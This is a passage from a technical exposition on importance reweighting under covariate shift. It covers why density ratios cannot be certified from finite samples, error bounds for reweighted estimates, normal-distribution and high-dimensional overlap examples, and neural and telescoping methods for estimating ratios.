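The limit of 2 has so far been an assumption. Urner points out that finite samples cannot verify that the ratio stays within a limit at every point, and that such a limit is often unrealistic. For example, if the training data are news articles and the target data are legal documents, some technical legal terms may never occur in training, and then no finite limit holds.

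Suppose an analyst has 1,000 inputs from each distribution, and the two samples look very similar. There could still be a region with probability 10^−3 in the target and 10^−9 in training, which gives it a weight of 10^6. The chance that all 1,000 target inputs miss this region is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, and the training inputs almost certainly miss it too. Yet the region adds 10^−9 × (10^6)² = 1,000 to the second moment of the weights. If the weights are close to 1 everywhere else, the effective sample size of the 1,000 training examples is about one, although the analyst may believe it is nearly 1,000.

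If the region's training probability were one in a trillion instead, it would add a million to the second moment, and the samples would usually look exactly the same. No method of analysis can avoid this. Suppose a procedure computes an upper limit on the second moment from any two samples, and the limit is correct at least 95% of the time for every pair of distributions. Two identical distributions have a second moment of 1. We can change them by adding a region so rare in the target that samples of this size almost never contain it, and so much rarer in training that the second moment exceeds a trillion. The procedure must then give a limit above a trillion at least 95% of the time. But the samples are almost always the same as before the change, so the procedure must also give a limit above a trillion about 95% of the time when the distributions are identical. The same argument works for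 any number in place of a trillion, so a distribution-free upper limit must be infinite at least 95% of the time, even when there is no shift.

Larger samples only move the problem to smaller regions. With a million inputs from each distribution, about 1,000 target inputs would fall in the region with target probability 0.001, and almost certainly no training inputs would. The analyst could then be 95% confident that the region's training probability is below three in a million, which would make its weight at least about 300. But the data would give no upper limit on that weight, and a region with a target probability of one in a million could still be missing from both samples.

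An analyst can estimate the ratio for sets of inputs that are common enough. Urner shows that, as with the set-based distance, the number of samples needed depends on the VC dimension of the collection of sets and not on N. For intervals on a line, about five million inputs from each distribution are enough to estimate every interval's probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. If an interval then contains 10% of the target sample and 5% of the training sample, its true ratio lies between 1.5 and 2.75. An analyst can use such estimates to reject an assumed limit on the ratio, but not to confirm that the limit holds at every point. For example, if U is a random half of a trillion points on a line, any interval with many points has a ratio close to 1, though every point's weight is 0 or 2.

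### Limits on certifying that two distributions are far apart

Samples also can't establish that the training and target distributions are very far apart, at least as measured by the KL divergence. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) considers procedures that compute a lower bound on the KL divergence from N training inputs, even when they are given the exact target distribution. If the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every pair of distributions, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ it is at most log N. At 99% confidence, the bound is at most 6.9 with a thousand training inputs, or 13.8 with a million, at least 96% of the time. Establishing a divergence of 100 would take around e^100 inputs, or more than 10^43.

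The proof compares the real training distribution with an altered one, in which each input has a 1/N chance of coming from the target instead. Every input is at least 1/N times as probable under the altered distribution as under the target, so no weight exceeds N and the KL divergence is at most log N. A sample of N inputs from the altered distribution has at least a 1/4 chance of containing none from the target, in which case it is distributed like a sample from the real training distribution. So if a procedure gives a lower bound above log N on real training data, it does so at least a quarter as often on the altered data, where the bound is wrong. If the procedure may be wrong at most δ of the time, it can give such bounds on real training data at most 4δ of the time.

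A simple test gives a lower bound close to this ceiling of 6.9. Suppose the whole target distribution lies in a region that contains none of 1,000 training inputs. With 95% confidence, the region's training probability is below 0.003, so the KL divergence is at least log(1/0.003), or about 5.8. The test gives the same bound whether the true divergence is 10 or 10,000.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same ceiling for the more usual case where the analyst has only samples from both distributions. Chatterjee and Diaconis found that reweighting needs roughly exp(KL) samples. But if a distribution-free lower limit on the KL divergence is at most log N, it cannot show that more than N samples are needed. By this criterion, an analyst with N training inputs can almost never prove that N is too few for reweighting to work.

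McAllester and Stratos prove a related limit for entropy, using the same birthday calculation as for the unknown half. When N samples contain no repeats, a distribution spread over vastly more than N² points looks the same as one spread over a moderate multiple of N² points. They also note that these results may not apply to lower bounds made for particular kinds of distribution. An estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. They suggest estimating mutual information (the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals) as a difference between two entropies. This gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it did better than lower-bound methods in their synthetic experiments.

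Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so rare regions with enormous weights cannot make it arbitrarily large. But estimating it on a large finite input space still takes many samples. The distance between training and target is 1/2 in the unknown-half example and 0 if they are identical. With far fewer than √N samples, inputs almost never repeat in either case, so no method can reliably tell the two cases apart. By the result of Cohen and colleagues, order N samples are enough to learn both distributions and compare them. Valiant and Valiant showed in 2011 that the number needed for a fixed accuracy is of order N/log N, which is smaller than N only by a logarithmic factor. For N = 2^40, that is around 40 billion samples, ignoring constant factors.

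### When the missed region hardly matters

An analyst who only wants an average can often ignore a region that is too rare to appear in the samples. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, a region with target probability 0.001 contributes at most 0.001 to the target average. An analyst who misses the region can still estimate the average to within about 0.001, plus the usual sampling error, if the weights are accurate elsewhere. Some algorithms for distributions from a known family use this fact to ignore regions that have little effect on the result.

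The second moment is misleading in such cases. With 1,000 training examples and a second moment of about 1,001, Sanz-Alonso and Wang's bound on the mean squared error is slightly above 4, which is vacuous. But only about one in a million such training sets contains an input from the region, and for the rest the reweighted average is about as accurate as if the region did not exist. The KL divergence, only about 0.013 here, reflects this better.

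The argument works only if the loss is bounded and the unknown part of the target is small. Without a bound, the model's squared error in the region could be 10,000, which would add 10 to the target average, and an analyst whose samples miss the region could not detect it. The unknown part is not small in the unknown-half example, where the analyst cannot tell which half of the training examples matters. The classifier that labels everything 1 has a true target error of either 0 or 1, but the unweighted estimate is about 1/2 in both cases.

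The unweighted estimate is that bad only because the labels are tied to U. Suppose instead that U is a random half of the 2^40 inputs, chosen without regard to the loss. The loss averaged over U then typically differs from the loss averaged over all inputs by less than one millionth. The ratio is still impossible to learn, but the analyst can ignore it and use the unweighted average. In the medical example, this would be reasonable if the exact patterns of answers that send patients to the clinic were chosen at random, but badly wrong if the clinic selected patients by diagnosis. With too few samples to produce any matches, the data look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know how the patients were selected.

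## Two normal distributions whose ratio is known exactly

In the unknown-half example, an analyst who knew the weights could have solved the problem with five training examples. In other cases, reweighting can fail and its error bounds can be vacuous even when the weights are known exactly. This can happen when the training and target distributions are both normal with known means and standard deviations, so that a short formula gives the exact weight of any input. In practice the analyst would have to estimate the means and standard deviations, which is comparatively easy for normal distributions.

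### Small shifts and unlimited weights

Let training inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the target have the same spread but mean μ. The weight is

w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2).

This ratio grows without limit as x moves in the direction of the shift, however small μ is. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, uses μ = 0.05, which gives two bell curves that are hard to tell apart on a plot. An input must lie 92 standard deviations out before its weight reaches 100, but a normal distribution gives even that region some probability, so no finite B bounds the ratio. Shalizi concludes that assuming bounded weights is "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". The second moment of the weights, however, is exp(μ²), which is only 1.0025 here, so 10,000 training examples count as 9,975.

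A change in spread can do more damage. If both means are 0, the weight is

w(x) = (σ_train/σ_target) · exp( (x²/2) · (1/σ_train² − 1/σ_target²) ).

If the training distribution is wider than the target, the weight is largest at the centre, where it equals σ_train/σ_target. If the training distribution is narrower, the weight grows without limit in both tails. The second moment is the target average of w(x), so it is finite only if the target's tails shrink faster than the weights grow. Cortes and colleagues show that this requires σ_train to exceed σ_target/√2, or about 0.71 σ_target. The second moment is then r²/√(2r² − 1), where r = σ_train/σ_target.

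| σ_train/σ_target | Largest weight | Second moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | unlimited | 1.59 |
| 0.71 | unlimited | 5.6 |
| 0.70 | unlimited | infinite |

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size by about a third when the training data have twice the target's standard deviation, but the weights have an infinite second moment when the training data have only half of it.

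A shift in mean and a difference in spread also make each other worse. Sanz-Alonso and Wang give a formula for normal distributions in any dimension, in which a shift of μ in the mean multiplies the second moment by exp(μ²/(2σ_train² − σ_target²)). A shift of half a target standard deviation gives a second moment of 1.28 on its own, and a training standard deviation 0.75 times the target's gives 1.59, but together they give almost 12.

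Cortes and colleagues describe what happens to a sample when σ_train is 1 and σ_target is 10. The training inputs lie in the middle of the target, but 10,000 of them seldom include any more than 4.3 from the mean, and only a third of the target lies that close. The weights should average 1, but in a typical sample they average about 0.3. A few extreme inputs have weights in the hundreds, compared with 0.1 at the centre, so they strongly influence which classifier the learner picks.

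Another of their examples has equal spreads and a large shift in mean. If μ is 10, then 10,000 training inputs seldom exceed 4.5, where the weight is 0.007. The reweighted estimates of the probabilities of any event and its opposite are then both close to 0, although the two probabilities must sum to one. Rescaling the weights to sum to one fixes this, but a single training example then usually has most of the total weight.

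### How large a gap the bounds allow

For a loss between 0 and 1, Cortes and colleagues bound the gap between a classifier's true target loss and its reweighted estimate from n training examples. Let B be the largest weight and S the second moment. For one classifier, fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives

gap ≤ B · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Bernstein's inequality also uses the second moment. With the same probability, the true loss exceeds the estimate by at most

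2B · log(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2S · log(1/δ) / n ).

Suppose one group makes up 9.2% of the target but only 0.092% of the training data, and the ratio is constant for everyone else. Each member of the group then has a weight of 100, and the second moment of the weights is 10. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap by 1.36, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. Bernstein's inequality bounds it by 0.10.

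The estimate is more accurate than either bound guarantees. If a model errs only on this group, its true loss is 0.092. The training data contain about nine members of the group, give or take three, and each adds 0.01 to the estimate, so the typical error is 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it allows for weighted losses that are 0 half the time and 100 the other half, which is impossible when the weights average 1. The second moment of the weights is at most B, so an analyst who knows only that no weight exceeds 100 can use 100 for S in Bernstein's inequality, which gives a gap of 0.26.

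A learner that picks the best of many classifiers needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. For a finite class, this bound adds the log of the number of classifiers to log(1/δ). With a million classifiers, the Bernstein gap grows from 0.10 to 0.30.

Neither inequality applies when the weights are unlimited, as in most of the normal examples. Cortes and colleagues prove a separate bound that needs only a finite second moment and weights that are never zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a true loss that exceeds its estimate by at most

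2^(5/4) · √S · ( (p · log(2en/p) + log(4/δ)) / n )^(3/8).

p is the pseudo-dimension of the losses, which extends the VC dimension to functions that can take more than two values. For S = 10 and the same sample size and confidence, the bound is 0.66 when p = 1 and exceeds 1 when p is 5 or more.

| Bound | What it uses | What it covers | Gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | B = 100 | one classifier | 1.36 |
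| Bernstein | B = 100, S = 10 | one classifier | 0.10 |
| Bernstein | B = 100, S = 10 | a million classifiers | 0.30 |
| Unlimited weights | S = 10 | a class with p = 1 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited weights | S = 10 | a class with p = 5 | 1.04 |

The 0.66 figure covers a whole class of classifiers, so the increase from 0.10 is not due to unlimited weights alone. For one fixed classifier, the variance of the reweighted estimate is at most S/n whether or not the weights have an upper limit. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a gap of 0.14, not much worse than Bernstein's. For Shalizi's shift of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an infinite bound on the gap, while the bound for unlimited weights is 0.21 when p = 1.

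That bound does shrink more slowly as data accumulate. Ignoring logarithms, halving a gap that shrinks like n^(−1/2) takes four times as many examples, but halving one that shrinks like n^(−3/8) takes more than six times as many. Shalizi traces the 3/8 to a simplification in the proof. The proof first gives a deviation of order ε·√(1 − ½ log ε), where ε shrinks like n^(−1/2). Cortes and colleagues replace this with the slightly larger but simpler ε^(3/4), and 3/4 of 1/2 is 3/8. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) keeps the logarithm and recovers the n^(−1/2) rate, apart from logarithmic factors. For S = 10 and p = 1, this lowers the gap only from 0.66 to 0.62 with 10,000 examples, but from 0.13 to 0.085 with a million.

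Any bound on the gap must depend in some way on the second moment. Cortes and colleagues show that, with at least some fixed probability, the gap for some classifier in the class is at least √((S − 1)/(4n)). The result requires a finite B, at least B²/(S − 1) training examples, and a class containing a classifier that is wrong everywhere. That classifier's true loss is 1 and its reweighted estimate is the average weight, so any deviation of the average weight from 1 is an error in the estimate. In the example with S = 10, the condition requires 1,112 examples, and the lower bound with 10,000 examples is 0.015. The guaranteed probability is below 1%, so the result establishes how the gap must scale with S and n but gives little information about a typical sample.

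### A simulation on both sides of the threshold

Cortes and colleagues also tested reweighting with exact weights in two dimensions. The target is an equal mixture of two normal clusters, centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the training distribution is an equal mixture of normal clusters centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Points within distance 1 of the origin are positive, and all others are negative. Among the lines tangent to the unit circle, the learner picks the one with the lowest reweighted training error.

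When the training standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, the average error over 40 runs was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, and it varied widely between runs. When it was 0.75 times the target's, the error fell quickly and learning succeeded. (Two sentences in the paper's introduction invert this ratio, but the figure's caption and the later discussion use the order given here.) Cortes and colleagues attribute the difference to the second moment, which is infinite at 0.3 and finite at 0.75.

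A finite second moment can still be enormous. If the target clusters have a standard deviation of 1 and the ratio is 0.75, the cluster at (0, 2) lies 2.7 training standard deviations above both training clusters. The second moment then exceeds 10^13, and every bound in the table is vacuous for 5,000 points. In that case the bounds would not explain why learning succeeded. The learner only had to rank a family of lines correctly, which can take much less than accurately estimating every bounded loss.

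Some approximate weights worked better than the exact ones. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound on the gap for any positive weights u(x), with one term for the bias from using u instead of w and another that grows with the second moment of u. This suggests accepting some bias to make the weights less variable. They sorted the training examples by weight, divided them into quantiles and gave every example the average weight of its quantile. Using one quantile amounts to no reweighting, and using one per example amounts to full reweighting. When they chose the number of quantiles by cross-validation, the error at a ratio of 0.75 fell faster than with the exact weights. Capping the largest 1% of weights made the results worse.

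### A hundred small shifts

Now suppose inputs have many independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, and the target mean is shifted by half a standard deviation in every one. Given equal numbers of training and target inputs, the best rule for telling them apart from one coordinate is right only 60% of the time. With 100 coordinates, it is right 99.4% of the time.

| Coordinates | Second moment | Effective size of 10,000 examples | exp(KL) |
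|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 7,800 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 12 | 820 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7 × 10^10 | 0.0000001 | 270,000 |

The 100 shifts combine into a single shift of √(100 × 0.5²) = 5 standard deviations along one diagonal, with no change in perpendicular directions. The number of coordinates matters only because it increases this total. If each of the 100 coordinates shifted by 0.05 instead, the total would be 0.5 and the second moment would still be 1.28. High dimension alone therefore does not make reweighting fail. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) describes classes of models, including some for sensors with a limited operating range, in which the error grows at most polynomially with dimension.

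The last column is the sample size suggested by Chatterjee and Diaconis. For a pure shift in mean, the KL divergence is half the squared total shift, or 12.5 with 100 coordinates. The log of the second moment is the whole squared shift, or 25. The second moment is therefore the square of exp(KL), so the two criteria differ by a factor of exp(12.5), or about 270,000.

The difference again comes from rare inputs with enormous weights. Under the target distribution, log w(x) is normal with mean 12.5 and standard deviation 5. Half of the second moment comes from inputs more than 5 standard deviations beyond the target's centre. These inputs have a target probability of about 3 in 10 million, so they barely affect the average of a bounded loss. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the variance is a poor measure of accuracy in such cases and often greatly overstates how many samples are needed.

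But 270,000 examples are not enough here, because log w(x) fluctuates so much that exp(KL) is only a rough guide to the number needed. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. In a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the reweighted estimate converges if and only if w(x)/n tends to zero for inputs drawn from the target, where n is the number of training examples. This means that nearly all target inputs must have weights far below n.

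With 100 coordinates and 270,000 examples, half of the target's probability lies where the weight exceeds n, the number of examples. The average weight, which should be 1, is below 0.5 in more than half of all samples of this size. With a billion examples, only 5% of the target's probability lies where the weight exceeds n, and the average weight is typically about 0.9. A realistic sample size for an error of 10% is therefore around a billion. This is several thousand times the estimate from exp(KL), but several thousand times smaller than the 7 trillion examples needed for a typical error of 10% according to the variance formula.

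Chatterjee and Diaconis's explicit error bound is too loose to be useful in this example. At 270,000 examples it allows an average error of 2.4 for a loss between 0 and 1, and it does not fall to 0.1 until about 4 × 10^17 examples. They say they did not try to make such bounds tight. Their criterion becomes more useful as the number of coordinates grows, because the KL divergence grows in proportion to that number while the fluctuations of log w(x) grow only in proportion to its square root. With 10,000 coordinates, their bound guarantees an error of 0.1 from about 10^665 examples, while the variance formula requires about 10^1088, though nobody could collect either sample.

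The criteria sometimes agree. *Beyond exponential tilting* analyses samplers for rare events in systems with little random noise and finds that, as the noise shrinks, the KL divergence and the variance give the same growth rates. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from several measures of distance and finds that the KL divergence and the second moment give sharper conditions than total variation distance.

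### Checking whether the sample is large enough

With two known normal distributions, an analyst can calculate the second moment and the KL divergence before collecting any data. More often, the analyst can compute the weights of the sampled inputs but not their averages over a whole distribution. Analysts commonly check the reweighted average by estimating its variance from the same sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this check can fail badly, because the variance estimate depends on the same rare inputs that the sample has missed.

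In the example with 100 coordinates and 10,000 training examples, the average weight is typically near 0.2, with an estimated standard error below 0.1. The true error is about 0.8. Chatterjee and Diaconis found the same problem when they used samples from 100 tosses of a fair coin to estimate averages for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated error stayed misleadingly small as the sample grew from 1 to a million. They also prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the check will probably have passed, no matter how far apart the distributions are. Their upper limit on that size is far too large to matter in practice (about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1), but the result means that passing the check cannot prove convergence.

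Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest accepting a sample size only if the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, is small, for example below 0.01. With 100 coordinates and 10,000 examples, one training example typically carries around 40% of the total weight, so this check correctly rejects the sample size. The effective sample size computed from the observed weights would be about 5, which is also a warning. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that checks like the effective sample size can fail in the same way as the variance estimate, but they have no proof.

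The largest-weight check can also pass when it shouldn't. In their counterexample, training inputs are uniform over N points, and the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. That point has a weight of about N/2, and every other point has a weight of 1/2. A sample much smaller than N will probably miss the special point, so all the observed weights are equal and the check passes, although the sample misses over half the target's probability. An analyst who can compute the weights but doesn't know their overall distribution might notice that they average 1/2 instead of 1, but not if the weights are known only up to a constant factor.

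### Why a bounded ratio is a stronger assumption in high dimensions

Assuming a bounded ratio would remove all these difficulties, but in high dimensions it would also exclude most shifts that an analyst might want to correct. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, by D'Amour and colleagues, studies comparisons between people who received a treatment and people who did not. Strict overlap is the assumption that everyone's probability of treatment, given their covariates, lies between η and 1 − η. When the groups are equally large and η is 0.1, this is equivalent to a density ratio between 1/9 and 9. Two normal distributions satisfy strict overlap only if they are identical, so the paper concentrates on other distributions.

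Their main result limits how far the means can differ. The shift in any coordinate is the training average of (w(x) − 1) times that coordinate's deviation from its training mean. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this shift is at most √(S − 1) times the coordinate's standard deviation. The same argument works along any direction, including that of the total shift, so if the coordinates are uncorrelated with standard deviation 1, the total shift is at most √(S − 1).

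If the ratio stays between 1/9 and 9, S − 1 is at most 7.1 and the total shift is at most 2.67, whatever the number of coordinates. The average shift per coordinate is then at most 2.67/√d, which is 0.84 for 10 coordinates, 0.27 for 100 and 0.027 for 10,000. A shift of half a standard deviation in every coordinate is impossible with more than 28 coordinates. Reweighting needs only the upper limit on the ratio. Without the lower limit, the total shift can be at most 2.83, which is only slightly larger.

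Strict overlap also limits how well any method can tell training inputs from target inputs. With η = 0.1, no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time, and the KL divergence cannot exceed 1.76. Each additional covariate either adds to the KL divergence or leaves it unchanged, so as the number of covariates grows, the average amount each one adds must shrink towards zero. If a classifier reliably separates training from target inputs with 95% accuracy on held-out data, then η = 0.1 is false. As with other limits on the ratio, a test can refute the assumption but cannot confirm it.

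The limit on the means is weaker when covariates are strongly correlated. If a hundred questionnaire answers mostly reflect one underlying trait, a shift in that trait moves all of them, and the average shift need not shrink as more questions are added. But this requires nearly all the variation in the covariates to lie in a few directions, which is a strong assumption.

Recording fewer covariates can create another problem. Ding (2023) explains in *A First Course in Causal Inference* that recording more covariates usually makes it more plausible that people with the same covariates are comparable, but also makes treatment more predictable and overlap less plausible. Covariate shift poses the same dilemma. Patients of the same age at two hospitals may differ in their chance of disease, while those who also have the same symptoms and test results probably differ less. But the more the records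 contain, the easier it is to tell which hospital a patient came from.

D'Amour and colleagues discuss several solutions. One is to assume that treatment depends on the covariates only through a simple summary, such as a few of the variables or an underlying class. Overlap in the summary then implies overlap in all the covariates. In reweighting, for example, if the populations differ only in their age distribution, the weights depend only on age, however many other attributes the records contain. The assumption is restrictive in treatment studies, because adjusting for the summary alone must then be enough to remove confounding.

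Another option is to assume something about the outcomes. If the outcomes depend on the covariates only through a summary, the groups need to overlap only in that summary. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, an analyst can estimate the effect where the groups overlap and apply it to people outside the overlap.

Analysts can also discard people whose probability of treatment is within η of 0 or 1. The estimate then applies only to those who remain, which changes the question unless the treatment effect is constant. In high dimensions, few people may remain. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share who remain is at most the error rate of the best classifier of treatment divided by η. With 100 normal coordinates, each shifted by half a standard deviation, that classifier errs 0.6% of the time, so at η = 0.1 at most about 6% of people remain. The exact figure is 1.8%.

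D'Amour and colleagues therefore suggest looking for methods that change the covariates instead of the sample, removing information that predicts treatment but is not needed to make the groups comparable. In the hospital example, the brand of scanner might reveal where an image came from but have no bearing on the diagnosis. Leaving it out would then improve overlap without making covariate shift any less plausible.

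## Neural networks that estimate the ratio between distant distributions

If the training and target distributions are both known normal distributions, a formula gives every weight. An analyst who has only samples can instead train a neural network to estimate the weights. This works well when the two distributions are close, but it becomes unreliable as the distance between them grows.

### From a classifier to a ratio

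One method pools equal numbers of training and target inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Let c(x) be the classifier's probability that x came from the target. For the best possible classifier, c(x) = p_target(x)/(p_train(x) + p_target(x)), so the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) equal w(x). In the age-group example, 1,000 inputs from each distribution include about 100 old people from training and 500 from the target. The classifier should therefore give an old person a probability of 500/600, or about 0.83, so the odds are 5, the correct weight. If the samples differ in size, the analyst multiplies the odds by the number of training inputs divided by the number of target inputs.

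A real classifier only approximates these odds. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) calls the log-odds a reasonable approximation to the log ratio when both samples are equally large. Small errors in c(x) change the weight most when c(x) is close to 1. Raising c(x) from 0.999 to 0.9999 hardly changes the classifier's accuracy but raises the weight from 999 to 9,999.

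Classification belongs to a wider family of methods, which Kitazawa (2024), in *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, analyses together. An f-divergence is the training average of f(w(x)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Each f gives a loss for an estimated ratio ŵ:

loss(ŵ) = E_train[f*(f′(ŵ))] − E_target[f′(ŵ)],

where f′ is the derivative of f and f*(v) is the largest value of uv − f(u) over all u.

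| Method | f(u) | Loss, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | u log u | E_train[ŵ] − E_target[log ŵ] |
| Least squares | (u² − 1)/2 | E_train[ŵ²]/2 − E_target[ŵ] |
| Classification | u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2) | E_train[log(1 + ŵ)] + E_target[log(1 + 1/ŵ)] |

The true ratio minimises all three. In the first row, for example, each input x contributes p_train(x)·ŵ(x) − p_target(x)·log ŵ(x), which is smallest when ŵ(x) = p_target(x)/p_train(x).

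### Why training has to stop early

In practice, sample averages replace the averages over the two distributions. If no input occurs in both samples, a flexible network can output huge weights at the sampled target inputs and tiny weights at the sampled training inputs. When the target inputs come from an unknown half of 2^40 inputs, 100,000 samples of each kind usually have no input in common. The true ratio has an average KL loss of 1 − log 2, or about 0.31. A network that outputs a million at every sampled target input and a millionth at every sampled training input has a loss of −13.8 on those samples. Replacing the million with a billion lowers the loss to −20.7, and larger outputs lower it without limit.

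The least-squares loss has the same problem. The classification loss cannot fall below 0, but if the two samples share no inputs, it approaches 0 only as the estimated weights go to infinity on one sample and to zero on the other.

The usual remedy is early stopping, which means ending training when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. This prevents the weights from diverging, but it doesn't supply missing information. If U is a random half of the inputs, the best result we can expect is a weight of 1 everywhere, as with averaging over neighbouring inputs.

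### An upper bound that depends on dimension

Kitazawa bounds the L_m error of the estimate, which is (E_train[|ŵ − w|^m])^(1/m). The L1 error is the average absolute error, and the L2 error is the root mean square error. A larger m gives the largest errors more influence.

The upper bound assumes that all inputs lie in a bounded region of diameter D, with the distance between two inputs measured as their largest difference in any coordinate. It also assumes that log w and ŵ are Lipschitz, meaning that log w changes by at most a per unit of distance and ŵ by at most b. These assumptions bound the ratio by exp(aD), because the weights average 1 and so some weight is at most 1.

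Let N be the size of the smaller sample and d the number of dimensions, with d at least 3 and m at most d/2. For large N, the bound is

L_m error ≤ (D/N^(1/d)) · ( a · (E_train[w^(2m)])^(1/(2m)) + b ).

The factor N^(−1/d) comes from the distance between a new input and the nearest sampled one. With a million samples, the factor is 0.01 in three dimensions but 0.87 in 100 dimensions, where halving it would take 2^100 times as many samples.

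Kitazawa's bound on the L2 error is almost useless in 100 dimensions. Estimating every weight as 0 gives an L2 error of √S, where S is the second moment of the weights. With a million samples, the bound is at least 0.87·aD·√S, so it can be smaller than √S only if aD is below 1.15. In that case, the largest weight is at most 3.2 times the smallest.

Even this bound may be too optimistic. The proof assumes that the early-stopped network is correct at the sampled inputs, up to an error of order 1/√N. Kitazawa argues that this follows if the held-out loss is within about 1/√N of its minimum. But the loss is quadratic in the error near its minimum, so this would normally guarantee only a typical error of order N^(−1/4). Early stopping also need not bring the loss that close to its minimum. Kitazawa cites a 2023 result of Lin, Ding and Han that no method's worst-case L1 error can shrink faster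 than N^(−1/(d+2)). For a million samples in three dimensions, that rate gives 0.063, while Kitazawa's gives 0.01. Kitazawa's rate is probably faster because the theorem covers only estimates that are already nearly correct at every sampled input.

### Why the ratio grows exponentially with the KL divergence

For m up to d, Kitazawa also gives a lower bound on the expected error for large N. With the constants from the proof, it is

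L_m error ≥ (1/N^(1/d)) · ( (E_train[w^m])^(1/m)/(e·a) − b·D ).

The KL divergence enters through the first term. Multiplying by w turns a training average into a target average, so

E_train[w^m] = E_target[w^(m−1)] = E_target[exp((m − 1) · log w)].

By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The right-hand side is therefore at least exp((m − 1) · E_target[log w]), or exp((m − 1) · KL). Taking the m-th root gives

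(E_train[w^m])^(1/m) ≥ exp( ((m − 1)/m) · KL ).

The right-hand side is always 1 for the L1 error. For the L2 error it is exp(KL/2), and for the L3 error it is exp(2KL/3). At a KL divergence of 14, the L2 and L3 values are about 1,100 and 11,000.

The average of log w here is over the target. Kitazawa writes P for training and Q for the target, so this average is KL(Q‖P). The paper's derivation also uses KL(Q‖P), but its main theorem is printed with KL(P‖Q), which makes it false in general. Suppose half the training inputs have weights near 2 and the other half have weights near 0. Making the small weights even smaller increases KL(P‖Q) without limit, while the square root of the weights' second moment stays near √2.

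The lower bound is much weaker than the exponential suggests, because the subtracted term b·D can make it negative. An estimate that changes by at most b per unit of distance can vary by at most b·D over the region. If it matches the true weights at the sampled inputs, b·D must be at least the difference between the largest and smallest weights. The first term is at most 1/e, or 37%, of the largest weight, because the theorem assumes a is greater than 1. The bound can therefore be positive only if the smallest weight is more than 63% of the largest. In that case the KL divergence is below 0.46, and the exponential factor is close to 1.

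The lower bound also assumes that log w differs between any two inputs by at least 1/a times the distance between them, so no two inputs can have the same weight. A continuous function cannot satisfy this on a region with two or more dimensions, because two separate paths from a low-weight input to a high-weight one both pass through every weight in between.

Jensen's inequality proves that the L2 and L3 norms of the ratio become large, so even a small relative error can be a large absolute error. The theorem does not prove that the estimation error grows exponentially.

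### Kitazawa's experiments

Kitazawa also measured the errors of networks with six layers. The training inputs were standard normal. In the main experiments, the target was the same distribution shifted a distance of √(2KL) in a random direction, so the true ratio was known. The samples came from unbounded distributions, which the theorem does not cover.

The first experiment used five-dimensional data, 10,000 training samples and KL divergences from 1 to 14. Over 100 trials, the median L1 error rose only mildly as the KL divergence grew. The L2 error rose steeply, and the L3 error rose even more steeply. The mild rise in L1 error is expected because the weights average 1, so an estimate of 0 everywhere has an L1 error of 1 for any shift.

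The measured L2 errors probably understate the true ones at large shifts. For a pure shift in mean, √S is exp(KL), or 1.2 million at a KL divergence of 14. Most of that value comes from inputs around 10.6 standard deviations from the training mean, and a test sample of 10,000 training inputs would almost certainly contain none of them.

A second experiment kept the KL divergence at 3 and used 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, with between 1,000 and 16,000 training samples. All three errors increased with dimension for both loss functions. The true ratio always varied along only one direction, so the extra dimensions made it harder to estimate but no more complicated. Kitazawa remarks that if the ratio depends on only a few coordinates, their number should determine the error, but a network first has to find the relevant direction.

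### Telescoping

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann proposed splitting a difficult ratio into easier ones in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020). They construct intermediate distributions, called waymarks, between training and target. With p_0 for training, p_10 for the target and nine waymarks between them,

w(x) = (p_1(x)/p_0(x)) · (p_2(x)/p_1(x)) · … · (p_10(x)/p_9(x)).

All the intermediate densities cancel. A separate classifier can estimate each factor, and multiplying their odds gives the full ratio.

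Waymarks can divide the shift of five standard deviations that resulted from 100 small shifts into ten smaller ones. To create a waymark, the analyst draws random pairs of one training and one target input and computes √(1 − β²) times the training input plus β times the target input. If the training and target distributions are normal with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 5, the waymark is normal with mean 5β and standard deviation 1. Raising β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 makes each shift half a standard deviation. Each is no larger than the original shift in one coordinate and has a KL divergence of 0.125, compared with 12.5 for the full shift.

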